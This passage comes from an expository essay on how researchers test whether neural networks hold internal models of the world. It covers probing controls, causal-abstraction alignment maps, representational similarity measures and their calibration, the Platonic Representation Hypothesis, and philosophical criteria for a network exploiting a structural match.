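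The first concerns word vectors, lists of numbers computed from texts, in which one direction may correspond to gender and another to the relation between a country and its capital. Counts of which words occur near which others already have a rough linear structure of this kind before any training, as researchers have known since latent semantic analysis. The report that introduced the GloVe word vectors included simple linear summaries of such counts as a baseline, and they came remarkably close to the final system. If a network receives these counts as input, a linear model of social or geographical facts inside it may just be its input passed along. Li and colleagues apply the same caution to the geography that others have found in language models.

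The other example is a theorem of Floris Takens about systems that change over time. Suppose the state of a system consists of n numbers and an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings form a smooth and reversible copy of the full state. The state of a weight on a spring, for instance, is its position and velocity. An observer who sees only the position can recover both from five readings in a row, because the difference between neighbouring positions indicates the velocity. Finding the velocity inside a network that predicts the next position is therefore less impressive than it looks, since a layer that merely stored its last five inputs would contain it too.

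The opposite problem arises at the output. If the task is to judge whether a text is favourable, any network that succeeds must have that information somewhere inside. Li and colleagues call a world model **emergent** if no simple function h on the output satisfies

h ∘ f₂ = g

so that the task did not force the model on the network. They use the word in this sense only, and not for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

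The unit that tracks the tone of Amazon reviews fits the definition as follows.

| Part of the definition | In the review network |
|---|---|
| World W | the reviewers, their feelings, and the collecting of their reviews |
| Observation α | writing and collecting the reviews |
| Input X | the text so far |
| Internal state Z | the activations of the units |
| Output Y | the next character |
| Model M | the writer's sentiment |
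| Allowed maps φ | judgements that a human labeller can make quickly |
| Allowed probes g | readings of a single unit |

The probe may read only one unit, so the fair comparison on the input side is a function that reads only one character. No single character shows whether a review is favourable, so by that standard the model is learned. It is also emergent, because the score for any one possible next character shows just as little. The verdict on "learned" depends heavily on the standard, though, because a function that could count words in the input could already make a fair guess from how often "excellent" and "awful" appear. The experiment that held the unit at zero or one tested a separate condition, whether the network uses the unit.

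### Random labels and random networks

Even linear functions leave a lot of freedom when there are many units and few cases. Imagine three units in the cart's network. All three are off in room A, only the first is on in B, only the second in C, and only the third in D. A linear probe finds the position exactly:

position = u₁ + 2u₂ + 3u₃

Now scramble the corridor, so that A has position 2, B has 0, C has 3 and D has 1. Another linear probe is again perfect:

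position = 2 − 2u₁ + u₂ − u₃

Four rooms give four equations, and the probe has four numbers to adjust, so it can fit any labels. Its perfect score on the true corridor is no evidence that the units mirror a corridor.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this kind of scrambling into a standard check. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which tag goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

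| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real task, and only the control shows how much the larger network could have memorised. The probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%) when the task was to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that probes are more accurate on the first layer simply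 because it makes individual words easier to identify.

This method has a weakness, because a high score on random tags may come from the activations rather than the probe. Activations that identify the word make memorising easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is also too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control, so the best strategy in the control is to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity is therefore more useful for detecting probes with too much freedom than for ranking probes with roughly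 the right amount.

Random labels show what the probe can do by itself. To test what the input would have supplied to any network, researchers put the same probe on a network with random connection strengths. Li and colleagues recommend a random function from X to Z as a check on whether a model is learned, because inputs and activations can differ so much in size that "equally simple" functions on the two are hard to compare. If no allowed probe can recover the model from the random function, the trained f₁ is probably doing something that matters. Hewitt and Liang cite a finding by Zhang and Bowman that trained and random networks are easier to tell apart when the probe has few training examples, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list.

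Both checks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random parts of speech to whole vocabularies, as Hewitt and Liang did. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes its directions from a separate set of examples, so memorising is less of a worry, and compares them with both scrambled labels and random directions. It measures each result against the control's spread as well as its average, since the two controls differ more in their spread. This improves on simply subtracting the average, because a gap of five points means little if random directions often differ by ten.

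### Interventions do not remove the problem

Interventions might rule out free matches, since a coincidence should not let anyone steer the network. The most severe test of this idea has come from causal abstraction, a method for checking whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher first uses a reversible function, the alignment map, to re-describe a layer's activations in new coordinates, and lets some of these coordinates stand for one of the algorithm's intermediate results. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, translates back, and lets the network finish. The researcher also makes the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm then give the same answer, and researchers usually train the alignment map to maximize it.

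*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map may be any reversible function, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The theorem's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer can produce every output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps. The result closely resembles the 1928 argument, because distinct activations provide enough items and the unrestricted map allows a free choice of relations among them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the result as a stronger form of Putnam's argument.

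Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps could be found in practice, since a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. In one experiment, a small network received four items and had to say whether the first pair and the last pair were either both equal or both unequal. It was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, accuracy for the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results, fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so accuracy no longer indicated where the network kept the intermediate results, as it had seemed to with linear maps. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random connection strengths, where guessing would give about 50%.

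The other experiment used four Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the answer is Juana. Only the two larger models learned to do this. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four, and reached 100% even on untrained models. The untrained models could not do the task, so the maps must have been performing it instead. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their score rose roughly in line with the model's ability at the task.

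Even the complex maps sometimes failed. One algorithm for the equality task, which first copies the whole first item, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still too small. The maps for the language models worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that had not appeared in the training sentences, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the fault.

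Geiger and colleagues base their response on this kind of failure. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map that gives the right control, however contrived, but deny that every such implementation is explanatory. They think an explanation should predict what the system will do with new kinds of input. They cite work in which an algorithm located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would still judge a price correctly after a change of currency. This requirement is sensible, but it means the present match alone can't settle whether the network's internal state counts as a model.

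Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but has no connection to later parts of the model. Its activation, a, is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. A separate direction, b, controls the verb, which is plural when b is above zero. For both "the man" and "the woman", b is −0.5, so both correctly get "is". The same state can be described by u = a + b and v = a − b, which are the old axes turned by 45 degrees and rescaled. For the man, u is −1.5 and v is −0.5, while for the woman, u is 0.5. Copying the woman's u into the man's sentence while keeping his v changes b, which equals (u − v)/2, to 0.5 and makes the verb plural. The map has connected a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction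 that controls the output, which makes it look as if the model used gender to choose the number of the verb.

Sutter and colleagues then found the same thing in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They used one of these maps to locate a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. Overwriting the variable changed the tens digit as it should. But when they deleted the two dimensions that contained it, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model adds without the variable, because networks can compensate for deleted parts, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge.

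### What simplicity costs

A restriction to simple maps rejects some genuine matches along with the false ones. Suppose two units code the four rooms as quarter turns around a circle, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The angle gives the cart's position exactly. The best linear probe is

position = 1.5 − u₁ − u₂

which gives 0.5 for both A and B and 2.5 for both C and D. It accounts for 80% of the variance and cannot tell neighbours apart. A researcher who allowed only linear probes would report a blurred model of the corridor, and one who also allowed angles would report a perfect one.

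Some networks do learn non-linear codes. Geiger and colleagues report that Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found "onion representations", in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's place in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a pretrained large language model where a variable that plays a causal role has a non-linear code, although some such variables take up several dimensions. This makes linear maps a reasonable first choice for such models, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the searches used linear tools.

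Sutter and colleagues (2025) offer no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the maps, and recommend deciding case by case. Their comparison of maps during training suggests linear codes, since the linear score rose along with the model's ability, but they say they can't turn this intuition into an argument. The definition by Li and colleagues does rule out leaving the maps unlimited. Widening the class of probes makes it easier for a network to contain a model, but widening the class of functions on the input along with it makes it harder for the model to count as learned. With no limit on either class, a network would contain every model for which its activations hold enough information, and none of them would be learned, because g ∘ f₁ is itself a function of the input. The choice of a class between single units and that extreme remains open. A claim that a network contains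 a model is therefore incomplete until it specifies the class of maps, and it is more convincing if the researcher also reports how the match and its controls change when the class is made a little larger or smaller.

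## Measuring how much structure is preserved

Even after a researcher has fixed the class of maps and run the controls, "the activations match the target" can mean several things. The match may preserve only the identity of the items, or also their order, their connections, or the distances between them. Each needs its own measurement, and researchers have sometimes used a score for one to draw conclusions about another.

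Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, offer a way to rank such measurements. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of structures that passes the first also passes the second. They compare two networks, but the idea also applies to a network and its target if the target has its own distances.

| What the match keeps | In the corridor | Usual measurement | What a perfect score leaves open |
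|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each room has its own activation | Accuracy of a probe that names the room | Every relation among the rooms |
| Order | Activations rise from A to D | Rank correlation | How far apart the rooms are, and whether the ends join up |
| Topology | A connects to B, B to C, C to D | Overlap of nearest neighbours or of connecting links | The length of each link |
| Distance | Every metre makes the same difference | Correlation between distances | Whether the network uses any of this |

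The activations 0, 1, 2 and 6 pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. They also fail a test between the last two, which requires only that the distances come in the right order. A and C are farther apart than C and D in the corridor, but the activations for A and C are closer together than those for C and D.

On a line, order and topology are almost the same, because a continuous one-to-one map can reverse the order of the points but can't otherwise change it. They differ when the target is a loop. A network could arrange the twelve months in perfect order along an open curve, with January and December at opposite ends, and a rank correlation would not reveal that the connection between those two months is missing.

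Four separate points have no connections between them, so any four distinct activations have the same topology as any four rooms. To compare finite sets in a useful way, researchers have to choose which items count as connected. They can link each item to its nearest neighbours, or use the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. Shi and colleagues prove that neither determines the other, though the order of all the distances determines both. The kinds of structure therefore can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest, and two networks can have the same nearest neighbours but different minimum spanning trees.

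### From small similarities to whole distances

Many targets, such as years or hues, vary continuously. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, have a theory of when a network preserves the topology of such a target and when it also preserves the distances. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. For the years of the twentieth century, the obvious candidate is the interval from 1900 to 1999 with distance |x − y|. For dates it is a circle with distance

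d(x, y) = min(|x − y|, 365 − |x − y|)

so that 31 December is one day from 1 January. On the network's side, each value has a vector of length one, which is a point on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions. Together these points form a curve or surface called the representation manifold.

Their first hypothesis, continuous correspondence, is that a continuous and invertible map φ takes each value z to its vector φ(z). If the set of values is also compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges), φ must be a homeomorphism, a map that can stretch and bend the set but can't tear it or join separate points. It therefore maps an interval to a curve that doesn't cross itself and a circle to a closed loop.

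The second hypothesis concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It requires that, for any two values closer together than some small ε,

CosSim(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The same g must hold everywhere along the feature, but nothing has to hold for values that are far apart.

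Theorem 1 draws a conclusion about long distances from this assumption about short ones. If η is a path through the feature's values and γ is the corresponding path along the manifold, their lengths L satisfy

L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) × L(η)

This is because the squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 × (1 − CosSim). For a small step, this is about −2g′(0) × d², so the step has length of about √(−2g′(0)) × d. A long path is a sum of small steps, all scaled by the same constant, so its total length is scaled by that constant too. The shortest route between two values therefore corresponds to the shortest route along the manifold.

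Suppose the cosine similarity of neighbouring years is 0.98. Each step on the unit sphere then has length √0.04 = 0.2, and the path across fifty years has length 10. No two points on the sphere are more than 2 apart, so the path must bend a lot, and the straight-line distance between 1900 and 1950 is a poor measure of the number of years between them.

### Years, colours and dates

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on how GPT-2 small represents years. They took activations from the model's seventh layer and isolated the part related to years using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. To estimate each year's position on the curve, they linked every point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path from 1900 through these links. The order of the positions matched the calendar almost perfectly, with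 rank correlations of 0.97 (Kendall) and above 0.99 (Spearman).

Distances along the curve did not match the ordinary distance between years, |x − y|, because recent years lay farther apart on the curve than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The correlation between distances on the new scale and distances along the curve was 0.99. The rank correlations did not change, since a logarithm does not change the order.

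The switch to a logarithmic scale deserves some suspicion. Any curve that doesn't cross itself matches *some* scale perfectly, because one can define the distance between two years as the length of curve between them, much as Newman defined a relation to suit his pairing. The logarithmic scale is more convincing than a scale defined that way, because it is a short formula and its one adjustable number comes from an outside fact. But Modell and colleagues adopted it after the plain scale had failed, so a model with a different release date would provide a fairer test.

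The vectors for colours and dates came from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a piece of text into 3,072 numbers. The colour names formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates also formed a loop. Distances along the date loop correlated with distances in the calendar at 0.97, but the evidence that the colour loop preserved distances was weak. Both results depend on principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the points vary most. The discarded directions often had clear structure too, so the 0.97 correlation applies only to a simplified version of the vectors. A single false link between two stretches of a curve that pass close together can also ruin the distance estimates by creating a shortcut.

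Two-dimensional plots can hide the bending. Engels and colleagues had found circles for the days of the week and the months in the language model Mistral 7B, but they plotted only the first two principal components. When Modell and colleagues added the third, they saw that the circles also curve up and down along it. They suggest that the extra dimensions are useful to the network. A linear readout can recover a value z from a gentle arc, but it needs more dimensions to recover z² or z³ as well. If so, the network uses the bends in its computation, and steering it along a straight line between two months may move its internal state off the curve.

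### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, can be used for most targets, which have no simple shape such as a line or circle to test against. It needs only a list of items and a way of measuring how different any two of them are. As *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes it, the researcher tabulates the differences between the responses to every pair of items. A second table holds the differences in the target, or in another network, and the score is the correlation between the two tables.

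For example, suppose two units in a network have activations (0, 0) for "red", (3, 0) for "orange" and (3, 4) for "blue", and people have rated how different the colours look.

| Pair | Difference to people | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 3 |
| Orange and blue | 8 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 9 | 5 |

The ranks agree, so the rank correlation is 1. People judge blue to be four times as far from orange as red is, while the network puts it only a third farther away, yet the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is still 0.92. A perfect rank correlation is also weak evidence with only three items. There are six ways to assign the three activations to the three colours, and one of them always gives a perfect rank correlation, so chance alone would produce this score one time in six.

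The RSA score doesn't depend on which unit does what, and rotating the whole activation space doesn't change it, so RSA can be used to compare a network with a brain or a colour chart. It also doesn't require training a probe, which could memorise the answers.

### Colour words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) applied RSA to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text. The target was CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space designed so that distances correspond to differences people perceive. In an earlier survey, 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common names and averaged the CIELAB positions of the samples given each name. They then compared these averages with the models' activations for the names.

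When the colour words appeared in simple template sentences, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.24 for the best layer of BERT and 0.23 for the best layer of ELECTRA. A τ of 0.24 means that two randomly chosen pairs of colours have the same order of similarity in the model and in CIELAB about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The match was statistically significant, and it vanished when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. "Violet" had purple, lavender and pink among its nearest neighbours in both spaces, but the finer order within such clusters was not consistent. Williams calls the result modest, and Abdou and colleagues thought a complete isomorphism unlikely.

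Much simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, also scored 0.23, and counts of how often words occur within three places of each other scored 0.17. The language models had a clearer lead when a linear probe predicted the CIELAB position. Their selectivity reached 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the best baseline. So text contains some of the structure of colour, and simple methods can extract a good part of it.

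Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes a table of similarities for each space, removes the row and column averages, and computes the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long vector. The match was still weak. In samples of 122 English descriptions, CKA peaked in the early layers at between 0.20 and 0.26, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. For three of the five text-only models it peaked at layer 0, which holds the stored word vectors before any computation. Descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", matched three to four times better than those without one, such as "dull teal".

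Loyola and colleagues also report that the layers with the best match are the best at colour tasks, such as separating warm colours from cool ones. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was 0.70 in one model, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they computed were significant, and about six would be significant by chance alone.

A weak match to CIELAB may be partly due to flaws in CIELAB itself. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, asked people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of 93 colours. Besides the usual RSA correlation, they used a method that tries to match the colours in one table of distances to those in another, using only the distances and no labels. They then counted how many colours it had matched to the same colour in the other table.

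| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | RSA correlation | Colours paired with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB, the colour code of computer screens | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Guessing would pair about 1% correctly. GPT-4 and CIELAB have similar correlations, yet one preserves nearly every colour's place relative to the rest, while the other preserves only the broad groups. The models' results come from their answers to questions, not their activations, so they are not evidence of an internal model. They do show that a correlation of 0.7 doesn't guarantee a fine-grained match. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, 2026) has since applied the same label-free method to the internal states of vision networks. It compared sixteen networks with human judgements and found the closest fine-grained match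 in CLIP, which learns from images with captions.

### How a score can mislead

If a window at the far end of the corridor makes each room brighter than the one before, a unit that registers only brightness will get a perfect score for position. No analysis of these four rooms can separate the two, because position and brightness produce the same table of distances. Separating them requires changing the stimuli, for instance by closing the blinds and measuring again. *Same Cause; Different Effects in the Brain* (2022) demonstrates the problem on simulated brain regions. The simulation varied the extent to which two regions responded to the same properties of a stimulus, but the RSA scores stayed flat.

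A few dominant dimensions can also determine the score. Suppose four rooms form a square, and three networks each use two units to track the cart.

| | First unit (west or east) | Second unit (south or north) |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 or 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Network 2 | 0 or 10 | always 0 |
| Network 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 10 |

Networks 1 and 3 both distinguish all four rooms, and a linear probe recovers each coordinate perfectly from either network. Network 2 doesn't distinguish north from south. Yet the distances in networks 1 and 2 correlate above 0.999, while those in networks 1 and 3 correlate at −0.49. This happens because RSA mostly reflects the unit with the larger range, which contributes nearly all of the distance.

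Trained networks have the same problem. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares many small networks trained on pairs of tasks, and warns that RSA misleads when some features drive the activations more than others. Duplicating a unit has the same effect as giving it a large range, because ten identical units add ten times as much squared distance as one. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that two networks with the same axes can therefore have arbitrarily different tables of distances, and proposes a correction. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks simple enough to solve exactly, and finds that RSA scores are unpredictable even for networks that compute the same function, unless something about the solution forces a single table of similarities. RSA is therefore poor evidence that a network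 lacks a structure when the score is low, or that it has all of the structure when the score is high.

### Larger models score higher by chance

Abdou and colleagues found that larger models matched CIELAB more closely. The best layer's τ rose from 0.08 in the smallest BERT to 0.24 in the largest. Larger models also have more layers, and the best score from many layers will be higher than the best from a few, even if all the scores are noise. That can't be the whole explanation, since the average over layers also rose, from 0.04 to 0.19. But the same problem can arise whenever models are compared by their best layer, and it affected a much larger claim.

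In 2024 Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed that AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from images or text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the models' ability. Maria Brbić, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, wondered what the scores meant. Her group began by asking why two random networks that had never seen data should score above zero, as she explains in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*

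Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. One is width, the number of units in a layer. When the activations have many dimensions and the researcher compares few items, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Shi and colleagues give the exact average after a random shuffle of n items,

√(p₁ × p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. With 200 dimensions each and 1,024 items, this is 0.20. Nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, has a chance level of k/(n − 1), which for ten neighbours is only 0.01 and doesn't depend on width. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, and models with 24 and 32 layers offer 768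 chances to get lucky.

The correction works for any similarity score. The researcher shuffles the items of one model, so that images no longer go with their own captions, and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, the score that only 5% of them exceed becomes the threshold t. For a score s with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

max((s − t) / (1 − t), 0)

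Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a pair of large models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.09, so the large models are less similar to each other than the small ones after correcting for chance.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for another global measure from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models matched on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a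 refinement of the Platonic one, since models that matched on all distances would also match on neighbours. They add that a lack of calibrated evidence for global agreement does not rule it out.

Shuffling corrects only for agreement that could arise by chance. The unit that registers brightness would pass the test easily, because its activity does match position in those four rooms. The correction is just as useful when one of the two tables describes a target, though what agreement between vision and language models reveals about the world is a separate question.

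### Whether the agreement is only local

Neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways, because it is local and it ignores exact distances. To separate these differences, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared minimum spanning trees, which connect the whole set of items but can be compared without using the lengths of the links. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and more capable models generally shared more. The researchers then gave a shared link less weight if its relative length differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% difference reduces a link's weight to 39%, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its score and tree overlap kept 35%. Stricter settings also flattened the rise in overlap with model size. These results suggest that the models share connections more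 than distances, and that the shared structure is not just local.

Shi and colleagues dispute part of this. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links the models shared were of this kind. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap. The models usually shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this overlap was not shown to increase with model size.

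Shi and colleagues also argue that the EPFL correction can remove a real trend. The layers with the highest chance level set the threshold for the best pair of layers, even if the best score comes from other layers. Among the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four model families they tested. LLaMA-1 contributed only three sizes, too few for a significant trend either way, so these results reopen the question of global agreement but don't settle it. Shi and colleagues also checked whether one model's distances were a stretched version of the other's, as the years in GPT-2 are a stretched version of the calendar. Stretching explained almost none of the disagreement between vision and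 language models, so no change of scale would reconcile them.

Even the agreement on neighbours depends on the size of the neighbourhood relative to the number of images. With 256 images, the vision and language models in the same study typically shared 9% of each image's ten nearest neighbours. With 16,384 images they shared less than 1%, because the ten nearest of so many images are far more alike and harder to rank. The overlap was still above chance, and it stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images. A claim that a network preserves its target's neighbourhoods therefore needs to specify their size.

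## Testing whether the network uses the match

A network can contain a perfectly ordered set of activations that has no effect on its output. Philosophers who base representation on structure therefore add the condition that the system must exploit the correspondence, or use it in a way that helps explain why it succeeds at a task. Williams finds broad agreement on this condition. Shea (2014) points out in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that in many cases a clear isomorphism exists but the system does not rely on it. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea also asks whether the isomorphisms in Ruth Millikan's theory of content explain anything.

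Requiring that the network use the match affects where researchers should look for it. Some theorists of consciousness propose searching the brain for the structure that best matches the similarities people report between colours. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, object that later processing may be unable to use the best-fitting structure. Similarly, when a researcher picks the layer of a network with the highest similarity score, later layers may be unable to use the structure found there.

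In the corridor example, two networks can get the same score while computing their outputs differently. Suppose the cart's network has a second unit for the room the cart should go to, which uses the same code as the unit for the room it is in. The network must output the distance to drive, forwards or backwards. A "look-up network" stores a command for each of the twelve possible trips. A "subtraction network" subtracts the current room's activation from the goal's and outputs the result in metres. If the rooms have activations 0, 1, 2 and 3, both networks are always right. Their activations in these two units are also identical, so no probe of the units can tell the networks apart.

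### What "exploited" can mean

Both networks exploit the correspondence in some sense. Artiga distinguishes five senses, each stricter than the last.

Under the weakest definition, the correspondence explains how the system uses its **vehicles**, taken one at a time. Some nocturnal crickets can hear the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose a cell in the cricket's ear is on when there is ultrasound and off when there is not. Relations between the cell's states are easy to match with relations between the sounds. For example, the cell might fire 50 times faster when on, and ultrasound might have 20,000 times the frequency of the usual background noise. But the cricket escapes because each state occurs at the right time, which is all this definition requires. The look-up network also meets this definition.

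A stricter definition also requires the system to use the **relations between vehicles**. Someone who travels from Paris to Berlin with a map relies on the distances between the dots as well as on which dot stands for which city. The cricket doesn't meet this requirement. If a drug made the cell fire 100 times faster when on, instead of 50 times, the cricket would escape just as often, provided the cell still came on at the right times. Even a literal map in the brain may not qualify. Neighbouring cells in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but possibly only because short connections save energy. If so, moving the cells without changing their connections wouldn't affect vision.

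Artiga gives learning in bees as an example of a system that does qualify. A bee learns to extend its proboscis, a tongue-like organ, in response to an odour that regularly comes with sugar. It links sugar to odours and colours more easily than to other stimuli, which suggests that the mechanism favours events likely to be causally connected. The useful relation is the connection between the bee's internal states for, say, yellow and nectar. Artiga imagines a child who paints every flower in a garden pink. Bees nearby learn to look for pink, while bees beside a sunflower field learn to look for yellow. Once the paint has gone, the bees near the garden have no reliable way to find nectar, because their internal connection no longer corresponds to a lasting one in the world.

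The third definition, which Artiga takes from Shea, also requires a component that is **sensitive to the relation**. The bee probably has none, since nothing in it needs to register how strong the learned connection is. Neural synchrony may be an example. The brain processes colour and shape in different places, yet it keeps track of which colour belongs to which shape. One hypothesis is that it does this by having cells for features of the same object fire in step. In a macaque, two cells fired in synchrony when a single bar crossed the areas they respond to, but not when two separate bars did. Other neurons may act as coincidence detectors, which respond when their inputs arrive together. The recordings support the match between synchrony and objects, but it is still uncertain whether the brain uses that match.

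The fourth definition requires **rich operations** on the vehicles. The numbers on football shirts allow only one operation, checking whether two numbers are the same. Template matching involves more, because an insect that finds food stores a snapshot of the view from there and later moves to reduce the difference between the snapshot and what it sees. Researchers disagree about how bees compute this difference, but one model averages the directions of the landmarks in each view and subtracts one average from the other.

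The fifth definition adds **off-line use**, meaning that the process can run without present input driving it. The standard example is a rat whose brain runs through a route before the rat sets off.

Artiga doubts that any of the five identifies a distinctive kind of representation. The weaker ones include simple mechanisms, and in the stricter ones the added features may matter more than the structure. A mechanism can also have one of those features without the others. A body clock, for example, can keep time for days without daylight and yet be a simple detector. This is a good objection to a theory that treats structure as the mark of representation, but the question here is only whether a network succeeds because of its structural match. For that, the network must use the relations, and a component sensitive to them would show how it does so. Rich operations and off-line use are further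 abilities that a modest internal model may lack.

### Strengthening and weakening the match

Artiga adopts a test from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and from Shea for whether a system uses relations. The test is to strengthen or weaken the correspondence between the relations and see how the system's success changes. If success rises and falls with the correspondence, within the limited range in which more similarity helps, that is evidence that the system exploits the correspondence.

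Everything else must stay fixed, which takes an extra step in the look-up network. If a researcher only overwrites D's activation with a new number, the network fails because it has no command stored for that number. To change only the relations, the researcher must also update the stored commands so that each activation still leads to the right command. The table gives the average error over the twelve trips after such a change. The subtraction network needs no update because its rule is the same for any numbers.

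| Activations for A, B, C, D | Look-up network, commands updated | Subtraction network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 m | 0 m |
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| 0, 1, 2, 6 | 0 m | 1.5 m |
| 2, 0, 3, 1 | 0 m | 2.3 m |

Only the subtraction network performs worse as the match gets worse. An ordinary intervention, which overwrites an activation and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, would disrupt both networks, so it would not distinguish them.

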